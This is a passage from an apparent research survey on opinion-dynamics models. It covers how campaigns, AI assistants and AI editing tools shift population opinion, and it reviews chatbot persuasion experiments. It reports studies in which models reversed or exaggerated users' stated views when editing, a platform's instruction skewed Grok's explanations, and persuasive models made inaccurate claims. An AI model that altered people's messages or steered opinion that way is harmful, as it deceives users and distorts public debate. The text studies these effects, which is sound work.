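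Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Opinion Maximization in Social Networks by Modifying Internal Opinions*, drop the assumption of symmetric influence and let stubbornness vary. Converting person i then adds ρ_i(1 − s_i) to the sum of final opinions, where ρ_i is the sum of i's shares in everyone's final opinion. One conversion doesn't change the gain from another, so the best set is the k people with the largest gains, and the problem is no longer NP-hard. Because ρ_i is difficult to compute for millions of people, Wang and colleagues first estimate every gain roughly, then refine only those near the cut-off until it is certain who belongs in the set. On their largest network, of 58.7 million people, finding the best 64 took between 3 and 29 minutes, depending on how they distributed stubbornness.

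In *Fast Computation and Optimization for Opinion-Based Quantities of Friedkin-Johnsen Model*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) study the reverse problem of lowering opinion by setting k innate opinions to 0. They allow some people's final opinions to count for more than others', as they might if only some people vote. Without those weights, symmetric influence would again make the answer trivial. Their method follows random walks from a sample of the population, and it took 34 seconds on a network of 41.7 million people. On the five networks where an exact solver could also run, it achieved 77 to 92 per cent of the exact solver's reduction.

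### Changing stubbornness

A campaign could also change how firmly people hold their views, rather than the views themselves. *Opinion Dynamics with Varying Susceptibility to Persuasion* (Abebe, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the person at the centre of a star-shaped network has an innate opinion of 1 but almost no stubbornness. Everyone else has an innate opinion of 0 and is only slightly more stubborn, so all opinions settle near 0. Changing one outer person's innate opinion to 1 raises the sum of everyone's opinions by about 1, whereas making the central person fully stubborn raises it by almost the size of the population.

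Changing an innate opinion can also work better than changing stubbornness. If everyone's innate opinion is 0 and the central person is fully stubborn, changing people's stubbornness cannot raise anyone's opinion, but changing the central person's innate opinion to 1 moves everyone else towards 1.

Abebe and colleagues prove that the campaign never needs to set a target's stubbornness between the lowest and highest values available. This is because a person's final opinion is a mixture of their innate opinion and what reaches them from others, and the campaign wants as much as possible of whichever is higher. Choosing the targets is still NP-hard, and the returns from adding targets do not reliably diminish, so the greedy algorithm's 63 per cent guarantee no longer applies.

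Their 2018 paper also claims to prove that the problem is convex, and therefore easy to solve, when the campaign can target everyone, but this result has not held up. *From classical to modern opinion dynamics* (2019), a survey, reports that a follow-up paper disputed one of the 2018 paper's findings, and Ristache and colleagues describe this version of the problem as neither convex nor concave. The 2018 proof relies on an inequality that holds only when the two people joined by a tie have no other ties. Abebe and Kleinberg later worked with a larger group on *Opinion Dynamics with Varying Susceptibility to Persuasion via Non-Convex Local Search* (2020), which no longer relies on convexity.

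### Elections, uncertainty and missing information

In an election, the average opinion matters less than which side the median voter is on. Ristache and colleagues study a campaign that changes the stubbornness of k people, whom they call stooges, to move the median past 0.5. This is harder than raising the average because moving a thousand people from 0.2 to 0.49 changes no votes. An algorithm that works step by step can use all k changes on shifts like these. Ristache and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result unless P = NP (meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve).

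Their algorithms nevertheless flipped the median in simulations on real Twitter networks by changing a small percentage of users. The median was unusually easy to flip in these networks because, in most of them, every innate opinion was either 0 or 1 and the two sides were almost equal in size. In the network of people arguing about a ban on beef, for instance, the average final opinion was 0.49 but the median was 0.09. When few people are in the middle, a small shift that gives the other side the majority moves the median a long way.

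So far we have assumed that the campaign knows everyone's innate opinion, which no real campaign does. *Robust Opinion Maximization* (Theologis, Terzi and colleagues, 2026) looks for the choice of stubbornness that gives the highest average opinion in the worst case, when some innate opinions are lower than the campaign believes. If the campaign knew every innate opinion, its best choice would be to make the most favourable person fully stubborn and give everyone else no stubbornness, so that the whole population adopts that person's view. This fails badly if the campaign has misjudged that person.

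The robust solution usually spreads influence over several people with high innate opinions. Suppose ten people appear to hold an opinion of 0.9, but at worst one of them really holds 0. Relying on one person could leave the average at 0, while dividing influence equally among the ten guarantees 0.81. Theologis and colleagues first calculate how much influence each person should have, then find levels of stubbornness that produce it. They prove that such levels always exist if everyone can influence everyone else at least indirectly. But this requires everyone outside the chosen group to have no stubbornness, which no campaign could achieve. A second version therefore limits how far influence can shift from its starting pattern.

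In *Adversaries with Limited Information in the Friedkin–Johnsen Model*, Tu, Neumann and Gionis (2023) study an attacker who knows the network but not the opinions of the people in it. The attacker raises k innate opinions to 1 to increase disagreement or polarisation, rather than the average opinion. In the disagreement experiments, an attacker who also knew the opinions was at most 1.4 times as effective as one who knew only the network. On a sample of 21,999 Twitter accounts, changing 1 per cent of innate opinions increased disagreement across ties by 86 per cent when the attacker knew the opinions and by 84 per cent when the attacker did not.

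However, choosing the accounts with the most ties reduced disagreement by 2 per cent. This is probably because people with many ties have almost no stubbornness in the classic form of the model, so changing their innate opinions hardly changes the opinions they express. Well-connected people are good seeds in the 2013 problem because the campaign fixes their expressed opinions, which makes them fully stubborn.

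This result does not carry over to average opinion. If influence is symmetric and a campaign changes innate opinions, converting person i raises total opinion by 1 − s_i wherever they are in the network, so a map of the network does not help the campaign choose whom to persuade.

| Work | What the campaign changes | Guarantee | Data used in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Innate opinions, to raise the average | Finds the best set exactly | Eight real networks, random opinions and stubbornness |
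| Sun and colleagues | Innate opinions, to lower a weighted average | Within a chosen margin of the best, with high probability | Six real networks, random opinions |
| Abebe and colleagues | Stubbornness, to raise or lower the total | None when the number of targets is limited | Several networks, including Twitter users discussing an election in Delhi, with estimated opinions |
| Ristache and colleagues | Stubbornness, to move the median | None possible unless P = NP | Twitter networks of 799 to 7,106 users, opinions inferred from posts |
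| Theologis and colleagues | Stubbornness, to raise the worst-case average | Best possible worst case | Four real networks of up to 1.3 million people, random opinions |
| Tu and colleagues | Innate opinions, to increase disagreement or polarisation | Within a constant factor of the best if opinions start close together and the attacker changes a fixed share of them | Networks of 34 to 22,999 people, some with estimated opinions and some with random ones |

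These experiments, like the media simulations of Out and colleagues, are not evidence about persuasion, because the researchers assumed that a campaign could convert whomever it chose.

### When one source already reaches everyone

Seed selection is valuable because only a few people can be converted. An assistant with a very large user base doesn't face this limit, so a useful question is how many seeds would have the same effect.

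In the base case, the assistant raises the average from 0.5 to 0.521. Now remove the assistant and let a campaign convert a fraction p of the population to a fixed opinion of 1. If everyone listens equally to everyone else, the average satisfies

x̄ = p + (1 − p)(λs̄ + (1 − λ)x̄)

With λ = 0.3 and s̄ = 0.5, this gives

x̄ = (0.15 + 0.85p) / (0.3 + 0.7p)

which reaches 0.521 when p is about 0.013. The campaign would have to convert 1.3 per cent of people, or 1.3 million in a population of 100 million, and they could never change their minds again. The first converts each add about 1.67 to total opinion, of which 0.5 is the change in their own opinion and the rest is their effect on others. If converts moved only to 0.7, the assistant's own position, the campaign would need 3.4 per cent.

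In a fully mixed population, people differ as seeds only in their own opinions, but in a real network a campaign could choose people with more influence. If ten times as many walks passed through each seed as through an average person, roughly 130,000 conversions would be enough, which is still far more than the sets of at most 1,024 people that Wang and colleagues tested. An organisation that could tilt a widely used assistant by this much would gain little from also converting a few hundred well-chosen people. Seed selection matters more to someone who has no such assistant and controls a limited number of accounts.

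### Whose use of the assistant matters most

The choice of person still matters in another way, because some people's use of an assistant affects the average much more than others'. Start from a population in which nobody uses the assistant, and raise person i's AI weight slightly. Per unit of AI weight, total opinion changes by

[sum of column i of (I − (I − Λ)W)^(-1)] × (1 − λ_i) × (ν − h_i)

where h_i = Σ_j w_ij x_j is the average view that person i hears from other people. This comes from differentiating the equilibrium equation. The last two factors give the direct push on person i's opinion, and the column sum gives the total effect of that push on everyone.

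The column sum is person i's reach. It is the expected number of visits to i if one random walk starts from each person in the population. It is high for people with many listeners, particularly if those listeners are open-minded and have many listeners themselves. The score ρ_i that Wang and colleagues use is this reach multiplied by λ_i.

The factor 1 − λ_i is the person's openness. Someone who barely listens to anyone will barely listen to the assistant either.

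The last factor, ν − h_i, is the difference between the assistant's position and what the people the user listens to would have said, because attention to the assistant replaces attention to them. The user's own opinion affects this factor only indirectly, by influencing those people.

Ristache and colleagues derive a formula with the same structure for changes in stubbornness. Making person i slightly more stubborn changes total opinion by the same column sum times s_i − h_i, because the person then replaces some of what they hear with their own innate opinion.

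A small example shows how the three factors can conflict. Ana, Ben, Cara and Dev stand in a line, and each divides their attention equally among their immediate neighbours. Their innate opinions are 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. Ben has stubbornness 0.8 and the others have 0.3. The assistant's position is 0.7.

| | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium opinion without the assistant | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
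| Reach (column sum) | 1.28 | 2.82 | 2.62 | 1.92 |
| Openness (1 − λ_i) | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Average view heard from others | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Assistant's position minus that view | −0.15 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Effect on total opinion per unit of AI weight | −0.14 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

Ben has the greatest reach, but his use of the assistant has little effect because he is stubborn and already hears views close to the assistant's. Dev's use has the largest effect, even though he is at the end of the line and only Cara listens to him. Raising his AI weight from 0 to 0.05 adds about 0.008 to the total.

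Ana's use of the assistant lowers total opinion, even though the assistant leans in favour. The only person she listens to is Ben, whose opinion is 0.85, and the assistant replaces part of his influence with a more moderate view. This could not happen in the 2013 problem, where seeds hold the highest possible opinion and adding one can never reduce the total. A campaign looking for a single seed would also choose differently, because fixing Cara's opinion at 1 adds 0.79 to the total, slightly more than the 0.76 from fixing Dev's.

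In a fully mixed population with the base-case numbers, everyone has a reach of 3.33, and the formula gives 3.33 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.47 for each person. If the effects were additive, an AI weight of 0.05 for everyone would raise the average opinion by 0.023. The actual rise is 0.021, because users also hear from other users, whose opinions have already moved towards the assistant's.

Real populations are much less even, partly because most people on social media read and rarely post. *Not Everyone Has a Voice, or an Ear, on Social Media* (Theologis, Gionis and colleagues, 2026) cites the "90-9-1" rule of thumb that about 90 per cent of an online community's members mostly read, 9 per cent contribute now and then, and 1 per cent produce most of the content. The paper extends the Friedkin–Johnsen model by giving each person separate probabilities of posting and reading in each round. Opinions then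 keep fluctuating, but their expected values follow the ordinary Friedkin–Johnsen rule with adjusted influence weights. In a simulation with two opposed communities of equal size, changing how much one side posted and read moved the average opinion between about 0.48 and 0.53.

The consequences can be larger for the assistant. Suppose everyone has stubbornness 0.3, nine people in ten never post, and people influence one another only through posts. A silent reader has a reach of 1, because nobody else's walk arrives there. The average reach must still be 3.33, so the people who post have an average reach of about 24. With an AI weight of 0.05, the average AI share is 7.6 per cent if only the posters use the assistant and about 3 per cent if only the readers do, although there are nine times as many readers. People who never post still talk to family and colleagues, so the real difference is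 probably smaller.

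## AI that rewrites or explains what people say to each other

So far the assistant has influenced people by answering their questions, but AI can also influence them by rewriting or explaining what they say to each other. Someone drafts a post, an AI tool polishes it, and their friends read the polished version, often without knowing a tool was involved. Or someone asks an AI tool to explain a stranger's post and remembers the explanation better than the post.

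Large platforms have offered both kinds of tool. For more than two years, LinkedIn had a button that improved users' posts. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* that the company replaced it in July 2026 with a proofreader meant to leave the user's voice alone. X has an "Explain this post" feature that runs on Grok.

### What AI editing does to a stated opinion

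In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested how nine language models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen) change the opinions expressed in texts they edit. People wrote the texts, which covered 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control, feminism and nuclear energy. The models had to improve tweets and turn one-sentence arguments into posts. They received ordinary requests, such as "Improve the following post", and a standing instruction to keep the user's voice and meaning.

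The researchers built five text classifiers for each topic to score the opinions. Each classifier converts a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then checks whether that list is closer to the average for texts labelled "in favour" or the average for texts labelled "against". A weighted average of the five results gives an opinion score between 0 and 1. This score put human-written tweets on the correct side 87 per cent of the time and arguments 90 per cent. The bias of an edit is the text's score after the edit minus its score before.

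On most topics, each model shifted opinions in a consistent direction, usually towards "in favour", as with gun control and feminism, but against atheism. The direction was largely the same across model families, perhaps because developers train them on much of the same internet text. Editing tools from different companies would therefore probably push opinions mostly the same way instead of cancelling each other out.

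The main analysis left out edits that moved a text across the midpoint, since few people would publish a post that contradicts their own view, but such reversals were common. The table shows how often they occurred with Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, and GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the test.

| Topic | Gemma: against → in favour | Gemma: in favour → against | GPT: against → in favour | GPT: in favour → against |
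|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 61% | 0.4% | 19% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 57% | 6% | 15% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 32% | 0.2% | 21% | 0.6% |
| Abortion (tweets) | 17% | 2% | 6% | 0.9% |
| Atheism | 1% | 19% | 4% | 2% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 22% | 2% | 11% |

Some reversals had little to do with politics, though their effect on readers is the same. One tweet mocked alarm about cracking ice and carried a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. Ministral's model failed to detect the sarcasm and returned a sincere warning about the climate.

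Tone may also explain part of the measured bias. AI editing tends to make writing more upbeat, and a classifier could mistake an upbeat text for a favourable one. Many tweets in favour of atheism make fun of religion, so a politer version would score as less atheist. A check by Tsirtsis and colleagues counts partly against this explanation. When they told Gemma to support conservative or liberal views, its bias moved in the expected directions, and the bias in favour of abortion weakened and even reversed as the instruction became more conservative. The score therefore responds to political content, but tone could still account for some of the bias without such an instruction. Ratings by human readers would help to separate the effects of tone and political content.

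The researchers also asked each model for its own opinion on each topic, by having it complete sentences with openings such as "Regarding abortion, I believe that". The correlation between these stated opinions and the editing bias was 0.41, so stated opinions account for only about a sixth of the variation in bias. The models even spoke favourably of atheism but edited posts against it. Finding out which way an editing tool pulls its users therefore requires testing its edits. Larger surveys of bias in AI writing, such as *IssueBench* (2025) with its 2.5 million writing requests on 212 political issues, measure which stance a model tends to take on an issue, not how it alters a stance that somebody has already written down.

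In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three language models revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021. The models changed the meaning significantly even when told to correct only the grammar. Their revisions all went in much the same direction, whereas human revisions of the same essays were smaller and went in many different directions.

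### The invisible neighbour

To work out what such edits do to a whole population, Tsirtsis and colleagues change one term in the Friedkin–Johnsen rule. When person j holds opinion x_j, others perceive f(x_j), where f describes what the AI does to a message:

x_i(t+1) = λ_i s_i + (1 − λ_i) Σ_j w_ij f(x_j(t))

In the simplest version, the AI moves every message part of the way towards a fixed position ν:

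f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

Here m, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the original opinion keeps. With m = 0.95 and ν = 0.7, a message with an opinion of 0.5 comes across as 0.51, and one with an opinion of 0.9 comes across as 0.89. Because each person's influence weights add to 1, the average view that person i hears is

Σ_j w_ij f(x_j) = m Σ_j w_ij x_j + (1 − m)ν

Putting this into the rule gives exactly the equation for a fixed assistant, with an AI weight of a = 1 − m. An AI that moves every message 5 per cent of the way towards ν has the same effect as an assistant that receives 5 per cent of everyone's attention. This is why Tsirtsis and colleagues call it an "invisible neighbor". The earlier results also hold. In the base case, the AI share is again 10.4 per cent and the average opinion rises from 0.5 to 0.521, even though nobody has asked an AI for an opinion.

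People can refuse to use an assistant, but they cannot stop others from editing posts with one. Suppose a random half of the population edits everything with AI, and everyone listens equally to everyone else. Each person then has an AI weight of 0.025 and an AI share of 5.5 per cent, whether or not they use the tool themselves. When half the population instead consulted an assistant directly, non-users had about half the AI share of users.

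Editing tools can therefore have a large effect with few users, provided those users write most of the posts. If only one person in ten posts, and all of them edit with AI, the AI share is the full 10.4 per cent for everyone, including the nine in ten who never use the tool. Explanations work more like an ordinary assistant, because the reader decides whether to ask for one.

### How the network amplifies the bias

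Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the eventual change in average opinion with what they call the one-off bias, which is the average change the AI would make by editing everyone's innate opinion once. In the linear version this is (1 − m)(ν − s̄). If everyone has the same stubbornness and receives as much attention as they give, then

shift in average opinion = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × one-off bias

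With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.95, the amplification factor is 0.7/0.335, or about 2.1. Multiplying this by the one-off bias in the base case, 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, gives the same rise of 0.021 as before.

The factor can be larger than 1 because the AI edits people's messages again after earlier edits have already influenced them. It is the sum of a series:

(1 − λ) + m(1 − λ)² + m²(1 − λ)³ + …

When people first read the edited messages, their opinions move by 0.7 of the one-off bias, because their anchors limit the shift. They then write messages from these shifted opinions, which passes on most of the first shift and moves readers by another 0.47 of the one-off bias. The next round adds 0.31. The AI adds its bias again in every round, which keeps opinions moving until they settle.

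The factor exceeds 1 when m(1 − λ) is greater than λ. With m = 0.95, that requires stubbornness λ below about 0.49. In the table, ν is set 0.2 above the average innate opinion.

| Stubbornness | Factor, m = 0.95 | Shift, m = 0.95 | Factor, m = 0.8 | Shift, m = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.2 | 0.062 | 3.2 | 0.129 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.021 | 1.6 | 0.064 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.010 | 0.83 | 0.033 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.004 | 0.39 | 0.016 |

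Heavier editing (m = 0.8) shifts opinion two to four times as far even though its factor is lower in every row, so a high factor does not mean a large effect. The average can't go past ν, so the factor is highest for edits that are too slight to matter much on their own.

### Simulations on a Twitter network

Real edits are not linear, so Tsirtsis and colleagues estimated f from edits made by Gemma 3 12B. They then simulated a Twitter network of 81,306 accounts and about 1.8 million follower links. A random fraction of the accounts used the AI for everything they posted. Innate opinions clustered around 0.25 and 0.75, and stubbornness varied slightly around a chosen average.

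The main example was abortion, with 40 per cent of people leaning in favour and an average stubbornness of 0.3. Without AI, the average opinion stayed on the "against" side, but it became more favourable as more accounts adopted the tool. Opinion shifted more on topics where the editing bias was stronger.

The researchers also compared 60 per cent adoption with none while varying stubbornness and the initial split on abortion. The average opinion always moved in the direction of the AI's bias. It moved furthest when people were not very stubborn and the AI sided with the smaller of two almost equal camps. The largest shift was 8.9 times the one-off bias. Networks from Facebook and Google Plus gave similar results.

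In the linear model, a factor of 8.9 would require stubbornness of about 0.1 or less. At 0.3, the factor cannot exceed 2.3, however light the editing is. The factor of 8.9 therefore probably arises because people barely hold on to their starting views, though the shape of the real edits may also contribute. Some of these edits exaggerate. For instance, Llama 3.1 8B rewrote a mildly feminist tweet, raising its score from 0.70 to 0.97. If f is steep around the middle of the scale, a small change in what people think produces a larger change in what others hear from them, which a straight line with m below 1 cannot represent.

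Curved transformations can also prevent individual opinions from settling. In the Twitter and Google Plus networks, some people's opinions kept changing when stubbornness was low, although the average opinion settled.

The size of the simulated shift depends on the assumption that adopters use the AI every time and publish whatever it returns. It also depends on the stubbornness values and starting opinions, which the researchers chose instead of measuring. All adopters use the same model, Gemma 3 12B, which reversed anti-feminist tweets more often than any of the other eight models, so another model might well have less effect.

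An adoption rate of 60 per cent is high but not absurd. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a study in which Pangram, a company that makes AI-text detectors, flagged 40 per cent of long LinkedIn posts and 30 per cent of short ones as fully AI-generated. But LinkedIn is a professional network, and people may use AI much less when they argue with friends about abortion.

### Do writers catch the changes?

Most of this effect would disappear if writers corrected the AI's edits before posting. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. In the main study, 1,501 British adults each gave their opinion on three political propositions as a rating, bullet points and a full paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph from one of these, and the writers edited it until it reflected their view.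 About 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without being told who or what had written them.

Writers changed the AI's paragraph only 23 per cent of the time, and most of their changes were minor. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63 per cent of cases, most often because they felt it expressed their opinion better, and preferred their own in only 16 per cent. Real writers with a reputation to protect may be more careful, but in this setting the assumption that people publish what the AI gives them is roughly correct.

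The AI-assisted paragraphs made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident to readers, on scales from 0 to 100. The writers also seemed better educated and richer. These distortions were largest when the AI had only a rating or bullet points to work from, but they remained when it had the writer's full paragraph. All three models distorted impressions in largely the same ways.

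This is a different kind of bias from the one that Tsirtsis and colleagues measured. Theirs pushes both sides in the same direction, while exaggeration pushes the two sides apart. We can represent exaggeration by f(x) = 0.5 + m(x − 0.5) with m slightly above 1. Under the same conditions as the amplification formula, the distance between the average opinion and 0.5 is then multiplied by

λ / (1 − (1 − λ)m)

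provided that (1 − λ)m is below 1 and nobody reaches the ends of the scale. A population that averages 0.5 stays there. One that averages 0.55 moves to 0.565 if λ = 0.3 and m = 1.1. Exaggeration thus helps whichever side is already ahead, whatever the AI's own position. (The value of m here is illustrative, since points of perceived extremity do not translate directly into the model.)

AI can also make writing more neutral. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and extensive use of a language model led to nearly 70 per cent more essays that took no side. Only 27 people were heavy users, so the size of this effect is uncertain. The finding need not conflict with the British results, because Röttger and colleagues always gave the AI the writer's stance, while heavy users in the essay study let the AI generate much of the text. AI may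 overstate an opinion it is given but hedge when it has to supply one.

AI assistance can also get a writer more attention. In one follow-up, Röttger and colleagues gave readers 20 pence for each paragraph and let them send any part of it to the author, who would supposedly receive three times that amount and could return some. Readers sent 1.56 pence more to AI-assisted writers. In another follow-up, with 7,996 readers, AI-assisted paragraphs moved opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than the same writers' own paragraphs. The advantage was 2.87 points where the AI had distorted impressions most and was not significant where it had distorted them least.

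In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, such an advantage would show up partly as larger influence weights for people who write with AI. This can shift the average opinion if they hold different views from everyone else. Suppose half the population writes with AI and has an average innate opinion of 0.6, while the other half averages 0.4. If AI-assisted writers get 10 per cent more attention than the others, and stubbornness is 0.3, the average opinion rises from 0.5 to 0.503, even if the AI doesn't change any stated opinion. This small shift favours whichever side uses the tools more.

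The distortions were hard to remove. Warning writers about them had no reliable effect on how often they edited the text or preferred the AI's version. Instructing the AI to preserve the writer's stance reduced the added extremity from 7.4 points to 6.2, but the reduction was not statistically significant. Generating several paragraphs and picking the one whose predicted stance was closest to the writer's own reduced it to 3.4. But writers liked these paragraphs less, choosing them over their own 49 per cent of the time instead of 59 per cent. The method also made writers seem less confident and less clear, reducing distortions they had welcomed.

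### When AI explains a post

When an AI explains posts, the platform can influence f directly through the instructions it gives the AI. Tsirtsis and colleagues audited X's "Explain this post" feature by recreating it from the instructions X had published. They selected 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life tweets, each from a different account, and asked Grok to explain each one five times. Every explanation contained three claims, for a total of 1,170. Another language model, GPT-5.4, classified each claim as for abortion, against it or neutral.

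Of Grok's claims about pro-choice tweets, 35 per cent supported the tweet and 10 per cent opposed it. For pro-life tweets, more than half were supportive and 4 per cent were opposed. After allowing for repeated explanations of the same tweet, the researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life tweet than a pro-choice one, with a 95 per cent interval from 9 to 38. The corresponding gap in opposition was 4 points.

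The researchers then removed each of the four guidelines in X's instructions in turn. The guideline to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary" accounted for 20 of the 24 points, and without it neither gap was statistically significant.

This comparison is more convincing than the original gap, which could have arisen just because a web search finds more support for the claims in the sample's pro-life tweets. The tweets were the same with and without the guideline, so differences between them cannot explain the effect of removing it.

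The audit covers only one topic, uses tweets from 2016, and relies on an AI judge rather than human readers to decide which side each claim supported. X can also change the instructions at any time. A lean in one feature doesn't determine the overall effect of AI on a platform. The editing models in the first experiment shifted posts in favour of abortion, while Grok's explanations leaned against it, so the two effects would partly cancel for someone who read AI-edited posts and then asked Grok to explain them.

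The model also simplifies an explanation's effect by treating its stance as the opinion the reader perceives, even though the reader can also see the original post. There is some evidence that AI context still influences readers' attitudes. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 2,004 people, in which those who saw an AI summary above or among search results reported attitudes closer to its stance than those who saw no summary.

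How much this matters on X depends on how often people ask. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 public requests to Grok from spring 2025, its first three months in X conversations. About 77 per cent of the users who called on Grok did so only once, and its replies typically reached few people. Of the requests, 4.4 per cent asked it to explain, summarise or translate something, while 17.8 per cent asked it to check a claim. These figures exclude the "Explain this post" feature, whose answers other users do not see.

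When people do ask Grok about a post, however, the post rarely also has a Community Note, a correction that X shows when enough volunteer reviewers with differing views agree on it. *Fact-check?* (2026) covers 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about. Only 3.3 per cent displayed a note, and for 84 per cent nobody had drafted one.

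## What persuasion experiments say about the size of the effect

The base case assumes an illustrative AI weight of 0.05. Several teams have measured how far a conversation with a chatbot moves a person's opinion, and their results give some idea of what the weight could be.

### From one conversation to an AI weight

Suppose a person's opinion has settled at x = λs + (1 − λ)h, where s is their innate opinion and h is the average view they hear from other people. In a round when they also talk to the assistant, their opinion becomes

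λs + (1 − λ)[(1 − a)h + aν] = x + (1 − λ)a(ν − h)

If the people around them hold roughly the same view as they do, ν − h is about equal to the gap g between the person and the assistant. So if the conversation moves them by e,

(1 − λ)a ≈ e/g

We can call this ratio, the fraction of the gap that the conversation closes, the pull of the conversation. A 4-point move towards a position 40 points away is a pull of 0.10. At a stubbornness of 0.3, that means an AI weight of 0.10/0.7, or 0.14. This is nearly three times the base case, but it applies only to rounds in which the person has such a conversation. If they have one every ten rounds, their average AI weight is 0.014.

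Experiments measure e well because researchers randomly assign participants to conversations. But researchers rarely ask participants where on the scale they would place the chatbot, so the experiments measure g poorly. A 9-point move could be a pull of 0.18 towards a position 50 points away, or of 0.30 towards one 30 points away.

Comparing chatbots that argue for opposite positions removes part of this problem. Suppose one group talks to a chatbot that argues for position 1, and another group with the same average opinion x talks to one that argues for position 0. If both chatbots have the same pull p, the first group's average opinion rises by p(1 − x) and the second's falls by px. The difference between the groups is then p, whatever the value of x.

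The chatbot's instructions matter too. Researchers tell the model to persuade people in some experiments, give it a hidden slant in others, and let it answer normally in still others. Only the last setup resembles how most people use an assistant, and there is the least evidence about it.

### Models told to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments. In them, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for a set stance, using one of eight persuasion strategies. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue on a 100-point scale, as did a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The average conversation lasted nine minutes and seven turns, although participants could stop after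 two turns and still be paid.

The average effect was 9.4 points relative to the control group, and 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the stance. The researchers estimate that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training could raise the effect to 15.9 points overall and 26.5 among those who disagreed. Conversation moved people 41 to 52 per cent further than reading a 200-word message by the same model.

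The models persuaded people mainly by giving them information. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.4 points on average. The researchers estimate that ten times as much computing power in training would add about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. The researchers also raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9 by having a second model pick its most persuasive replies. That made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so an organisation would not need a frontier model to run a persuasive chatbot.

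The models were less accurate when they were more persuasive. Overall, 81 per cent of their claims were accurate, but for the newer GPT-4o the figure fell from 78 to 62 per cent when the researchers told it to use information. In the most persuasive conditions, nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate. But false claims do not seem to have been more persuasive than true ones. A model told to fabricate information made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. The Friedkin–Johnsen rule has no term for accuracy, and these results give little reason to add one.

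If the models argued for the top of the scale and participants started at about 50 on average, the pull was 9.4/50, or 0.19. If those who disagreed started at about 25, their pull was 15.2/75, or 0.20. These starting points are guesses, but the larger effect on opponents fits the averaging rule, under which people move further when they start further from the stance. A strict bounded-confidence model would predict that people far from the stance hardly move. However, part of the difference arises because people who already agree have less room to rise, and participants in a paid survey may tolerate arguments that they would walk away from at home.

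Chatbots shifted support for presidential candidates less than support for policies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, 2025) ran experiments before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American experiment, 2,306 people talked to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Bailey and Torres (*AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, 2025) report that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 elections. If these voters started about 85 points away from full support for Harris, the pull was just under 0.05 (3.9/85).

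The chatbots also changed how people said they would vote. Talking to the Harris advocate instead of the Trump advocate raised the share intending to vote for Harris by 3.1 percentage points. The comparable effects in Canada and Poland were between 6 and 10 points when the chatbots could use their full range of arguments. Each of these figures compares two opposing advocates, so a single advocate would probably have had about half the effect. Canadians became 7.2 points more likely to choose the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre after talking to his advocate, but only 2.5 points more likely when the chatbot had to avoid facts and evidence.

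All participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press release on the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2025). That could have made them more resistant than usual, or just more attentive.

A much smaller experiment tested whether changing the values an argument appeals to is enough to persuade people. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 Americans discuss defence spending with one of three chatbots. One favoured cuts, one favoured increases and one stayed neutral, but all three used the same facts. The researchers describe their study as a test of framing, but it also tests deliberate persuasion, because they instructed the two partisan chatbots to "persuasively convince the user".

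On an eight-point scale, the average preference fell by 0.44 with the chatbot that favoured cuts, fell by 0.25 with the neutral one, and rose by 0.18 with the chatbot that favoured increases. The gap between the two partisan groups therefore grew by 0.63 steps, or 8.9 points on a 100-point scale. This implies a pull of about 0.09 if the chatbots argued for opposite ends. Only the chatbot that favoured increases differed significantly from the neutral one. Another 178 recruits dropped out or did not complete the required six exchanges, so the results describe people who were willing to keep talking.

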